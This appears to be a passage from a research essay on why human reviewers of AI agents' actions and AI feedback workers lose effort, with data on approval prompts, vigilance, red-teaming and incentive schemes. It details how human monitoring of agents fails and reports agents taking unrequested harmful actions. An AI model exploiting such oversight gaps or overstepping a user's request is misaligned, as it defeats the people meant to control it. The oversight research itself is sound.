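Suppose a machine screen stops 90% of failures and passes everything else to a human reviewer. An attentive reviewer misses 16% of the failures that reach them, so 0.10 × 0.16 = 1.6% of all failures get past both layers. If the reviewer is loafing and misses 34%, the total rises to 3.4%.

| Share of failures missed | Attentive reviewer | Loafing reviewer |
|---|---|---|
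| No screen | 16% | 34% |
| Screen that stops 90% | 1.6% | 3.4% |
| Failures the screen never stops | 16% | 34% |

On average, the screen is well worth having, even if it makes the reviewer careless. Together, the screen and a careless reviewer do better than an attentive reviewer alone as long as the screen stops more than about 53% of failures.

The last row covers failures that may get past the screen every time, perhaps because its developers never thought of them. If the screen makes the reviewer careless, the reviewer misses more than twice as many of these failures.

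How much this matters depends on how bad those failures are. Suppose nine failures in ten are of a kind the screen always stops, and each would do 1 unit of harm. The screen never stops the tenth, which would do H units. For every ten failures, an attentive person alone lets through 0.16 × (9 + H) units of harm on average, while the screen and a loafing reviewer together let through 0.34 × H. Adding the screen therefore increases the total harm if H is more than 8.

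The 1.6% and 3.4% figures also assume that people catch the failures a screen misses as easily as any others. Data from Anthropic suggest that they may not. In its experiment, 1,053 paid testers did coding work with an agent, and each of them saw one clearly dangerous command in a permission prompt. The command never actually ran. Anthropic also gave the same commands to its automated check:

| | Check blocked it | Check allowed it |
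|---|---|---|
| Tester blocked it | 137 | 6 |
| Tester approved it | 800 | 110 |

The testers caught 15% of the commands that the check blocked, but only 5% of those it allowed. The check alone missed 11.0% of the commands, and adding the testers' decisions would have lowered the miss rate to 10.4%. If the testers had caught both kinds equally often, the rate would have fallen to 9.5%. However, the 5% is based on only six catches. The testers also worked without the check, so these figures don't show whether having it would have made them more careless.

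Two people who work together may complement each other better than two who work independently. In Cymek's experiment with visible marks, pairs found 67% of the targets in the final part, slightly more than the 63% expected from two people working independently.

### How carefully do people approve an agent's actions?

The testers in Anthropic's experiment caught only 13.6% of the dangerous commands, but people might protect their own files more carefully. The testers worked in a test environment, not on their own projects, so a destructive command threatened nothing they cared about, and v in the effort model was probably close to zero. They also knew that someone was evaluating them but not what for, and may have concentrated on the code.

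Anthropic's data from real use are consistent with the experiment. Among sessions that its safety system had flagged, 6.3% of those with manual approval contained a seriously harmful action that the user hadn't explicitly asked for, compared with 2.4% of those with the automated check. This evidence is weaker than the experiment because users chose their own setting, so the two groups may have been doing different work, and because a model graded the harm.

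Many users opt out of approving AI actions. Anthropic reports that 62% have at some point turned off permission prompts or told Claude Code to stop asking about shell commands, and that a quarter of interactive sessions start with the prompts off. This fits the effort model, which predicts that fewer people will take on work that seems to have little point if they can opt out. But people who value the review would also turn the prompts off if they found them too disruptive.

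*Don't Let AI Agents YOLO Your Files* (2026) examined 290 reports of problems with agents and files, and found that user review played a part in 105. In 80 of these, the user had switched on automatic approval. In 31, the approval prompt did not make clear what the command would do. For example, a user may have to approve a setup script without seeing its contents. Reading such a prompt twice doesn't help, so some bad approvals come from poor information rather than low effort.

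People also approve actions they didn't ask for when they have seen only a few prompts. In *Do User-Authored Permission Policies Improve Protection Against AI Agent Overreach?*, Yan (2026) had 113 people without software backgrounds supervise a simulated agent through 18 everyday actions, seven of which went beyond the user's request. One group approved or refused each action, and a second relied on an AI reviewer. A third wrote rules in advance, choosing "allow", "ask" or "never" for spending money, sending information, deleting things and reading private data.

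The people who wrote rules blocked 20 percentage points fewer of the unrequested actions than those who reviewed everything (95% interval 8 to 32). They chose "ask" for 114 of their 140 rules, so most decisions still came back to them. They personally approved 133 of the 148 unrequested actions that went ahead in their group.

This result doesn't fit well with the idea that approval fatigue explains most bad approvals, because the rule-writers saw only 11 prompts on average instead of 18. Perhaps writing rules made them feel protected and made the later prompts seem like a formality. Yan did not test this, and the three designs differed in several ways. Some of the approvals may not have been mistakes, since a user can welcome an action they didn't request.

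### Are the failures just too rare?

People can miss far more targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* (Kunar, Moronfolu and Jagota, 2025) describes an experiment by Wolfe and colleagues in which reducing the share of images that contained a target from 50% to 1% raised the share of targets missed from 7% to 30%.

In *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect*, a meta-analysis of 62 such comparisons, Caruso, Fox and colleagues (2026) found that people are much more inclined to answer that there is no target when targets are rare, a shift of about 1.8 standard deviations. People's ability to tell targets from other things didn't reliably change. The true shift is probably smaller, because small studies tended to report larger effects and fewer than half of the eligible comparisons had usable data. The shift was also larger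 in experiments where people were told after every answer whether they were right, which approvers rarely find out.

This shift can happen without laziness. Suppose a certain warning sign appears in 80% of dangerous commands and 10% of safe ones. If half of all commands are dangerous, a command with the sign is dangerous 89% of the time. If one in a hundred is dangerous, a command with the sign is dangerous only 7.5% of the time. An approver who blocks commands that are probably dangerous will block this one in the first case and approve it in the second, despite reading it equally carefully in both.

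The mistake in the second case is to treat a missed danger as no worse than a false alarm. By the rule from the malaria example, someone who thinks a miss is twenty times as bad as a false alarm should block any action with more than a 4.8% chance of being dangerous, which includes this command. So approvers may need to know how bad each mistake is, as well as try harder.

A newer experiment suggests that inattention does explain many of these misses. In *Low prevalence targets are primarily missed due to mind wandering*, Dewis, Hout and colleagues (2026) analysed data from 60 people who searched for the letter T among Ls in 1,420 displays. The T appeared in half of the displays for some people and in a tenth for others. After a quarter of the displays, the researchers asked people whether they had been thinking about the task. In most of the analyses, mind wandering accounted for most of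 the extra misses when the T was rare.

The two explanations are hard to separate because someone who stops paying attention and keeps pressing "absent" will miss targets and raise few false alarms, much like someone who looks carefully but needs stronger evidence to report a target. Dewis and colleagues also relied on people's reports of their own thoughts. They varied how rare the T was but not whether people's minds wandered, so something else may have caused both the wandering and the misses.

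Rarity can't explain much of Yan's result, however, because 39% of the agent's actions went beyond what the user had asked for.

### Does attention fade?

Research on fading attention began with radar operators in the Second World War. In experiments described in *The vigilance decrement* (Klein and Feltmate, 2025), the psychologist Norman Mackworth had people watch for occasional signals over long periods, and they detected fewer after the first half hour. A half-hour break, a telephone call or feedback on their performance reduced or prevented the decline, but urging them to be especially attentive did not. Other experiments have found a decline within five minutes when the task is demanding, according to *An investigation of cardiac vagal tone over time*.

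The best evidence from real work is more reassuring. *Fatigue and vigilance in medical experts detecting breast cancer* (Taylor-Phillips, Jenkinson and colleagues, 2024) covers 360 experts who read the mammograms of more than a million women in England. Their cancer detection rate didn't measurably change as they worked through 200 cases without a break of 20 minutes or more. The share of women they called back for further tests fell from 4.7% to 3.2%, so there were fewer false alarms. They also sped up from 74 to 55 seconds per case, which is another reason not to assume that fast work is careless.

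A Norwegian study that Taylor-Phillips and colleagues describe did find that readers detected about 5% fewer cancers after 100 cases than at the start, though the study could not count the cancers they missed.

Approvers of AI actions seem to do much worse than the English experts. In Anthropic's experiment, testers caught about 17% of dangerous commands early in a session but about 5% after 50 or more prompts. Each tester saw one dangerous command, so the two figures come from different people, and those who got through 50 prompts may have been clicking quickly from the start.

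They may also have reasonably learned from experience to expect harmless prompts. Someone who starts with no idea how common dangerous prompts are, and then sees n harmless ones, can use Laplace's rule of succession to estimate a 1/(n + 2) chance that the next is dangerous. That is 14% after five prompts and 2% after 50. Vigilance can therefore fall over a session because of learning as well as tiredness.

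Unlike the testers, the mammogram readers were experts, chose when to rest, had no other task to get back to, and were examining images of real patients. These differences could have protected their attention. Kunar and colleagues suggest that finding cancer is intrinsically motivating, which may prevent the decline. That is plausible, but Taylor-Phillips and colleagues had no comparison group doing the same work with less at stake.

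*Advances in vigilance research* (Lupiáñez, Luna and Smilek, 2026) acknowledges that researchers still disagree, after more than 75 years, about why attention fades. *Understanding vigilance and its decrement* describes one view, that people lose motivation and become more reluctant to report a target, though they perceive it as well as before. If that is right, fading attention and doubts about meaning overlap, so researchers can't isolate the effect of doubt simply by subtracting the effect of fading attention.

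Whatever the cause, fading attention means that asking people to review more can make a system less safe. *Oversight Has a Capacity* (2026) reaches this conclusion using a mathematical model of a tiring reviewer, not human participants. Anthropic's catch rates roughly illustrate the effect. Suppose a system sends a person hundreds of prompts, ten of them dangerous. If the person catches 5% of the dangerous ones, they stop 0.5 dangerous commands on average. If the system instead sends only a few prompts, including six of those ten, and the person catches 17%, they stop about one.

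### When the machine is usually right

People who rely on a machine may look at information without taking much of it in. *Lean back or lean in?* describes an earlier experiment in which people failed to notice an automated system's error even though they had opened the information they needed to detect it. Kunar and colleagues report that, in research on mammograms, software that marks suspicious areas helps people find rare cancers when it is accurate, but people rely on it too much and miss more cancers when it is wrong.

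Mitchell, Ghosh and Passi (2026) argue in *AI Agents Push Humans Out of the Loop* that human oversight gets worse with time, because people who oversee automated systems lose the skills they need to do it. They describe experienced developers who assume that code is correct if it passes its tests, or that an agent will do what its plan says. Their paper reviews existing research and doesn't measure how quickly these skills fade. Lost skill is a separate problem from low effort, because an approver who no longer understands the code can miss a problem even when trying hard to find it.

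Mitchell and colleagues also warn of a feedback loop if developers train agents on human feedback from poor oversight. Each approval click would then act as a training label. Careless approvers mostly err by approving actions they should have rejected, so their mistakes would be more systematic than random.

Relying on a good machine can also be a sensible use of time. Suppose one approval prompt in 1,000 is for a dangerous command and reading a prompt properly takes 20 seconds. An approver then reads for about 5.6 hours per dangerous command. If an automated screen first removes 90% of the dangerous commands but hardly any of the others, this rises to about 56 hours. The approver may understand what the review is for and still decide it isn't worth the time. *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) cites an Anthropic system card that makes a similar point,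 that more autonomous agents are harder to oversee casually and give users reasons to oversee them less.

As with the circuit-board robot, trust in the machine lowers p in the effort model, so overreliance and doubts about meaning overlap too.

### Has anyone isolated doubts about meaning?

None of the experiments on approving agents' actions varied whether people thought their review mattered. In the closest test, Kunar and colleagues had 40 people without medical training search 500 mammogram images, 20 of which contained a cancer. Half first read a neutral passage about breast screening. The others read about the harm that wrong diagnoses do and learned that the research might help save lives.

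People who read the second passage missed fewer cancers, by 0.87 standard deviations, and took longer to decide that an image showed no cancer. They became more willing to report a cancer but not detectably better at recognising one, much as knowing about malaria made the blood-cell counters report more infected cells. Here, though, false alarms did not detectably increase.

In one way this is a better test than Chandler and Kapelner's experiment with discarded labels, because the passages didn't differ in what they said about pay or checks. But the second passage also told people it was vital to search as well as they could, so it mixed meaning with an instruction. Like Grant's experiments with callers, this experiment added meaning instead of taking it away. With 20 people per group, the size of the effect is very uncertain.

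In another pair of experiments in the same paper, participants read that finding rare targets matters for detecting cancer and weapons, then signed a pledge to search as well as they could. This reduced misses when they searched for letters but not when they searched mammograms. Kunar and colleagues suggest that people looking for cancer may already have been as motivated as they could be. That explanation doesn't fit well with the later experiment, in which stressing the medical importance still helped.

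Their work also shows why asking approvers how hard they try is a poor way to measure effort. Some participants received false feedback that they were missing about 40% of cancers, twice as many as most people. They took longer over images without a cancer, missed fewer cancers and raised more false alarms. Yet they rated their own effort at 3.8 out of 5, while people told they were doing well rated theirs at 4.5.

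Motivation may matter less than how rare the targets are. *Graded prioritisation of targets in search* found that people detected rare targets better when those targets earned a larger reward, but the reward affected their search less than how common a target was.

To test whether approvers catch fewer dangerous commands when their decision doesn't matter, researchers could truthfully tell some approvers that their decision determines whether an action runs, and others that an automated check will decide anyway. Pay and the chance of a quality check would have to be the same for both groups. If each person saw one dangerous command and the first group caught 13.6% of them, as Anthropic's testers did, the study would need about 2,300 people per group for an 80% chance of detecting a one-fifth drop in that rate. Planting more dangerous commands in each session would reduce the number of people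 needed, but dangerous commands would no longer be rare.

### How hard do red-teamers search?

A red-teamer has to think of requests that might make the model fail, whereas an approver only has to judge the command on the screen. The red-teamer's effort therefore determines which failures can be found at all. The table shows the chance of finding a failure at least once if every attempt has the same independent chance of exposing it.

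| Chance per attempt | 100 attempts | 50 attempts |
|---|---|---|
| 10% | Over 99.9% | 99.5% |
| 1% | 63% | 39% |
| 0.1% | 9.5% | 4.9% |

A red-teamer who makes half as many attempts still finds the common failures, but finds the rarest ones only about half as often. A bored red-teamer might also make all 100 attempts but repeat one idea with small changes. The chance of finding anything new would then be lower than the table suggests. A manager who counted attempts would see no difference.

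Red-teamers in a large group may reasonably wonder whether their search adds anything. If nine colleagues make 100 attempts each at the failure in the middle row, the chance that they all miss it is about 0.01%, so a tenth person would add almost nothing. For the failure in the bottom row, the chance is 41%. Social loafing would therefore do the most damage to the search for rarer failures, where an extra person is most useful.

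Research on red-teamers has focused more on strain than on motivation. *The Human Factor in AI Red Teaming* (2024) concerns how the work affects their well-being. In *When Testing AI Tests Us* (2025), Pendse and colleagues argue that red-teamers' unmet mental health needs are a workplace safety concern. They compare red-teamers with actors, therapists, conflict photographers and content moderators, whose professions have developed ways to protect mental health.

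*AI red-teaming is a sociotechnical problem* (2024) draws on research about content moderators, some of whom have developed post-traumatic stress disorder. It warns that repeated exposure to disturbing material could harm red-teamers too.

These works don't measure how many failures strained red-teamers find. Strain could plausibly make people avoid the most disturbing scenarios, which would leave gaps where a failure might do the most harm. But strain is different from doubt about meaning, since someone may find the work distressing because they take the danger seriously. An employer who responds by stressing how important the work is could add to the pressure.

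Automated red-teaming could raise or lower people's effort. If software finds the easy failures first, people have to search longer between discoveries, which is tedious and gives them fewer signs that their work is useful. But software could take over the most repetitive and upsetting attempts. A developer could test which effect is larger by planting the same hard-to-find failures for red-teamers who work with the software and for others who work without it.

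## What keeps effort up, and what does each remedy cost?

Check items with immediate feedback have the best experimental support, but they work only where someone already knows the right answer. Telling people what their work is for costs very little, but nobody knows how long it helps. Some popular ideas about work design, such as giving reviewers more power over the outcome, have not been tested directly.

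### What can an employer truthfully say?

An employer who has to hide the client's name can still explain the purpose of the work. Telling workers that "these comparisons will train a chatbot that answers medical questions" connects the task to a use without identifying anyone. *Flaw or Artifact?* (2025) used partial disclosure on a small scale, with three students who each spent about six hours judging AI answers. They knew that their work would go into a research paper, but the researchers withheld the topic to limit bias. This shows that partial disclosure is practical, but there was no comparison group to test whether it motivates anyone.

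A stated purpose can bias people's answers, as it did in the malaria experiment, so an employer should probably also explain how bad each kind of mistake is.

Showing people how their work was used is harder. Liu, Wang and colleagues (2025), in *How Humans Help LLMs*, note that developers can't trace a model's performance to one labeler because they pool each person's labels with other people's and often with AI-generated data. An employer can truthfully tell a worker, for example, that 400 of her 450 comparisons went into the training data, but not that they improved the model. No experiment has tested either message on feedback workers. Cha, Oh and colleagues (2022), in *The Grind for Good Data*, interviewed 19 machine-learning practitioners and recommended helping annotators understand their work, but didn't measure the effect.

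In the fundraising experiments, meeting a beneficiary had a lasting effect but a letter didn't, so a message may not be enough. If labelers are similar, a lasting effect would require a real user of the model to spend time with them, which a secretive client may not allow. Such a meeting could also backfire with workers who would rather the project failed.

### Pay and clearer instructions

Laux, Stephany and Liefgreen (2024), in *Improving Task Instructions for Data Annotators*, tested pay and instructions together. They asked 307 people to decide whether each of 100 building entrances was barrier-free for a wheelchair user. One group had a vague standard, which was that a wheelchair user must be able to get in without help. Another had detailed rules, which allowed a doorstep of up to 2 cm and required ramps to have a handrail. A third had incomplete rules. Everyone earned £4.50, and half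 of each group could earn another £3 if at least 8 of 10 randomly chosen answers were correct.

| | Accuracy | Seconds per image |
|---|---|---|
| Vague standard | 74.9% | 2.56 |
| Detailed rules | 85.6% | 2.95 |
| No bonus | 78.2% | 2.47 |
| Bonus | 80.1% | 3.14 |

Detailed rules seem to have worked much better than money, but one of the researchers had created the answer key by applying those same rules. Someone given the vague standard who accepted a gentle ramp without a handrail was marked wrong under a rule they had never seen. Much of the 10.7-point gap therefore reflects a lack of information rather than effort. That is still useful to an employer, since even careful people can't follow a rule they haven't been told. People given incomplete rules scored only 76.8%, so the details mattered.

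The bonus is a better test of effort because it didn't change what people knew. People offered the bonus took 27% longer and got about two more images right. Someone who is right 80% of the time has a 68% chance of passing the 8-out-of-10 test for the bonus. The bonus therefore cost roughly £2 per person, or about £1 for each additional correct image, compared with base pay of 4.5 pence per image. Laux and colleagues suggest that a smaller bonus might have worked as well.

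A newer experiment found no significant effect of a bonus. In *Confirmation bias*, Recchia, Mangat and colleagues (2025) had 192 people question a language model and then choose between two answers to a difficult question. Half of them knew they could earn a £6 bonus, but only if the model became at least ten percentage points more accurate by imitating their way of asking questions, and nobody earned it. The bonus didn't depend on the person's own accuracy, so this is a weak test of paying for careful judgments.

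Some payment schemes make the work worse. In *The Challenge of Variable Effort Crowdsourcing and How Visible Gold Can Help*, Hettiachchi, Schaekermann and colleagues (2021) paid Mechanical Turk workers to draw boxes around every face in photographs with 1 to 14 faces. They scored the boxes from 0 to 100 by how closely they overlapped the correct ones, with 0 for a missed face. The average score was 73.7 under ordinary pay, but 59.5 when workers received 4 cents up front and the rest afterwards as a bonus for each correct face. The researchers suspect that workers didn't want to put in effort for a bonus that was only promised.

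### Check items and planted failures

Check items raise the chance that someone checks the work, which is k in the effort model. Hettiachchi and colleagues used visible check items. On one photograph in five, workers saw the correct boxes next to their own after submitting. The average score rose to 75.5. A free warning that poor work could exclude people from future tasks worked about as well as paying a bonus.

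An improved version reached 79.3. It checked workers often at first and then less often, showed them a running score, offered bonuses, and blocked those who kept failing. Workers took no longer per photograph than without checks. The main cost is paying for work that produces no new data. Over 100 photographs, the regular schedule uses 20 as checks, and the improved version's schedule uses about 11.

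Hettiachchi and colleagues can't separate the effects of effort and learning on the improvement, because seeing the correct boxes also teaches people how to draw them. Many workers also left after a few tasks, once they encountered the checks, so part of the improvement may come from who stayed. An employer may not care which explanation is right, as long as enough workers remain.

For people who approve an AI agent's actions, the equivalent is a planted failure, a command that looks dangerous but can't run. Planted failures could help by raising k and by making danger less rare. By the rule of succession used earlier, two planted failures among 50 prompts would raise an approver's estimate of the chance that the next one is dangerous from about 2% to about 6%. The drawbacks are a few more interruptions and perhaps a habit of treating real dangers as drills. No study has tested this remedy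 directly. Anthropic planted commands to measure its testers' attention, but didn't tell them to expect any.

### Checks when nobody knows the right answer

Preference labels are hard to check because even careful people disagree. Liu, Wang and colleagues calculate that, in three of four preference datasets, an expert would have to inspect 100 to 500 of a person's labels to tell reliably whether that person was careful. If someone produces 1,000 labels a week, an expert would have to inspect a few hundred of them, and an employer who can afford that might as well hire experts to do the labeling.

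One way around this is to check only the comparisons with an obvious answer. In *Incentivizing High-Quality Human Annotations with Golden Questions*, Liu, Cai and colleagues (2025) asked 90 people to pick the safer of two AI answers in nine cases. Two were check items, and getting both right earned a bonus worth half the base pay. The check items looked like the other comparisons for 45 people and included an instruction such as "Please select Response 1" for the rest.

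When the checks looked like ordinary items, people who passed were right on 92.2% of the other comparisons, and people who failed on 81.1%. When the checks were instructions, the figures were 90.3% and 83.3%. Disguised checks may therefore be better at identifying careless workers, though the difference could be chance in such a small sample. Everyone faced checks and a bonus, so the experiment doesn't show that either made anyone more careful.

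A more basic limitation is that these items include only comparisons for which a reward model gave one answer a probability above 99.99%. A worker who skims for anything obviously dangerous will pass, even if they guess on the close comparisons, where a developer most needs a person's opinion.

More checks don't fully solve the problem either, because workers can adjust to the pass mark. Suppose the bonus requires getting 80% of the check items right. With 10 items, improving from 85% to 95% accuracy raises a worker's chance of a bonus from 82% to 99%. With 100 items, the chance is already about 93% at 85% accuracy, so the same improvement adds only about 7 percentage points. A worker who cares only about money will aim just above the mark. *OmegaUse-OfficeVal* (2026) describes a scheme that also rewards speed. Among annotators whose office tasks pass an expert's check, the top quarter by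 daily score earn 1.5 times the base salary, and finishing faster improves the score. The paper doesn't compare this scheme with ordinary pay.

A bonus that rises with every correct item avoids the sudden jump in pay at a pass mark. In Liu, Wang and colleagues' theory, the employer loses something by not being able to see effort directly. That loss shrinks roughly as 1/n with a per-item bonus, where n is the number of checks, but only as 1/√(n log n) with a pass mark. Going from 100 checks to 400 therefore removes about three quarters of the loss with the per-item bonus and a little over half with the pass mark.

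They also propose a check that needs no correct answer, which is to show people some comparisons twice. If a person is careful on a share η of items and guesses on the others, the chance of giving the same answer both times is

1/2 + η (1 − δ)/2

Here δ measures how much even careful answers vary. If δ is 0.1, someone who is always careful gives the same answer again 95% of the time, and someone who is careful 80% of the time does so 86% of the time. By a rough calculation, an employer could tell them apart with about 50 repeated items. But the participants in *Memory-Aware Reward Modeling* favoured the same answer 68% of the time. If they were all careful, δ was 0.64, and an employer would need about 1,000 repeated items.

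This method assumes that careless people choose at random, but someone who always picks the longer answer is consistent and would get the full bonus.

### Regular contact among raters

In *Annotator in the Loop* (2024), Schmer-Galunder, Wheelock and colleagues replaced isolated crowdworkers with two groups of four raters, who judged whether online comments showed qualities such as curiosity or moral outrage. The raters learned the project's aims at their interviews and helped refine the definitions during training. They then met a researcher every week to discuss difficult examples and see how well they had agreed. As the raters grew more confident, the meetings served mainly to keep up their motivation and look after their mental health.

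The new raters' agreement averaged about 0.52 across five qualities, 0.248 higher than in an earlier dataset labeled by crowdworkers. The measure, Krippendorff's alpha, is 1 for perfect agreement and 0 for what chance alone would produce. This is a large difference, but the researchers didn't assign anyone at random, and the new raters were also interviewed, trained and paid by the hour. The comments differed too, because the team had picked ones likely to show the qualities, and it noticed that agreement fell in weeks when some qualities were almost absent.

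Raters can also agree more while becoming less accurate. If two people are each right 80% of the time and make independent mistakes, they agree on 68% of yes-or-no questions. If they meet and both adopt a reading that is right 70% of the time, they agree on every question but make more mistakes. Schmer-Galunder and colleagues acknowledge that their measure doesn't show quality. Discussion also makes raters' mistakes less independent, which weakens a majority vote.

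The method is expensive. Training each rater took seven hours, which cost $105 at the starting wage of $15 an hour, not counting the researcher's time. At that wage and the required minimum of 30 comments an hour, each judgment cost up to 50 cents. Contact also didn't make the work pleasant for everyone. Asked about toxic comments, one rater described the work as at times "disillusioning and demoralizing".

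### Breaks and rotation

Short breaks can keep people working longer. In *Inserting Micro-Breaks into Crowdsourcing Workflows*, Rzeszotarski, Chi and colleagues (2013) gave Mechanical Turk workers at least an hour's worth of one of three tasks. Some occasionally saw a comic, some could gamble part of their earnings in a fair game, and the rest had no breaks. Each of the nine combinations of task and break condition had 30 workers. The table shows estimates from the researchers' regression of how much work people did compared with those who had no breaks.

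| Task | Comic | Game |
|---|---|---|
| Rating Wikipedia articles | 4.6 times | 3.0 times |
| Merging database entries | 2.8 times | 1.3 times (not significant) |
| Identifying images | 1.5 times (not significant) | 0.5 times |

The biggest effects look too large to be typical, and a few very persistent workers could strongly influence the results in groups of 30. The game seems to have driven people away from the quick image task, perhaps because it interrupted them. Accuracy and speed didn't change significantly. Breaks kept people at the task without making them noticeably more careful, so they help an employer who is losing labelers more than one whose approvers have stopped reading what they approve.

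No study has directly tested rotation among feedback workers. Replacing people every 50 prompts might help a lot if Anthropic's testers caught fewer dangerous commands late in a session because they were tired. It might help less if they had learned that prompts are usually harmless, because they would still expect that on their next shift.

### Judging before the AI's answer appears

Showing people an AI's answer first can undermine the reason for asking them. In *Just Put a Human in the Loop?* (2025), 410 annotators labeled subjective material with or without AI suggestions. The suggestions didn't make them faster, but did make their labels more like the AI's. Evaluating a model against those labels raised its F1 score, an accuracy measure from 0 to 1, by as much as 0.56 for some categories.

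*Who Goes First?* (Fogliato, Chappidi and colleagues, 2022) tested an alternative, which is to have people make their own judgment before they see the AI's advice. Nineteen veterinary radiologists looked for 33 possible findings in X-rays of 40 dogs. Some saw the AI's advice immediately, and others only after recording their own diagnosis. Those who judged first agreed with the AI less often, whether it was right or wrong, and took no longer. They rarely changed their minds after seeing its advice, and when they disagreed with it they were less likely to want a colleague's opinion.

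Judging before seeing the AI's advice keeps people's judgments independent, but not necessarily accurate. The AI outperformed these radiologists, so those who saw its advice immediately did slightly better. For preference labels, independence usually matters more, because a developer can get the AI's opinion without paying a person.

Guessing before consulting the model doesn't protect people who have little basis for their guess. All of Recchia and colleagues' participants guessed first, and were right 55% of the time. After they consulted the model, the average probability they gave to its answer rose from 53% to 81%, and their final accuracy of 71% was below the model's own 75%. Confidence may explain the contrast with the radiologists. In a small analysis of 27 people, *Supporting Calibrated Reliance in AI-Assisted Decision-Making* (2026) found that those who were surer of their first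 answer were less likely to switch to the AI's. *Stuck on Suggestions* (2026) found that time pressure increased the influence of AI advice on people assessing pathology images.

### Visible contributions and real power

If people loaf because nobody can tell who did what, recording who made each decision should help. The *International AI Safety Report 2026* (2026) notes that overreliance on automated systems seems to vary with accountability. But no experiment has tested whether feedback workers try harder when their contributions are visible, and visibility may also change their behavior in unhelpful ways.

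*AI Recommendations and Non-instrumental Image Concerns* (2025) tested how people use AI advice when they worry about how they look to others. They followed advice from an 85% accurate AI 4.5 percentage points less often and became 2.7 points less accurate, without spending more time. When they overrode the AI, their own answers were right only about 25% of the time. Replacing the AI's answers with these on 4.5% of decisions accounts for the 2.7-point loss. An approver who wants to look diligent might likewise block harmless commands without reading them more carefully.

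Giving reviewers power over the outcome should raise p, because their judgment then decides something. This remedy also lacks a direct test. The raters who helped to refine their own definitions had some power, but they also had training and meetings, so the effect of power alone is unknown. The drawback is that reviewers' mistakes then have consequences too. A reviewer who can stop a release or strike out a rubric criterion can delay good work. An employer who offers this power and then routinely overrules people may also leave them more cynical than before.

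### Meaning or supervision?

Pay and check items sustain effort through supervision instead of meaning. That effort disappears when the checks stop, and it may never extend to work that nobody knows how to grade. Explaining the work's purpose, reporting how it was used and giving reviewers real power are attempts to restore meaning. These remedies could in principle raise effort even on work that nobody knows how to grade, but they have the least evidence from feedback workers.

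Meetings provide some recognition and some surveillance, since the researcher who listens to a rater's reasoning also sees their agreement scores. Making contributions visible gives recognition only if somebody responds to them, and otherwise amounts to surveillance. Clear instructions help people direct the effort they already make, and breaks make it less tiring, but neither provides recognition or surveillance.

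Employers can combine the two approaches, but the combined effect may not equal the sum of the separate effects. Purpose helped in the malaria experiment only when the AI agent offered support instead of giving orders, so the wording of a check may matter as much as its frequency. Employers can test different wordings cheaply.
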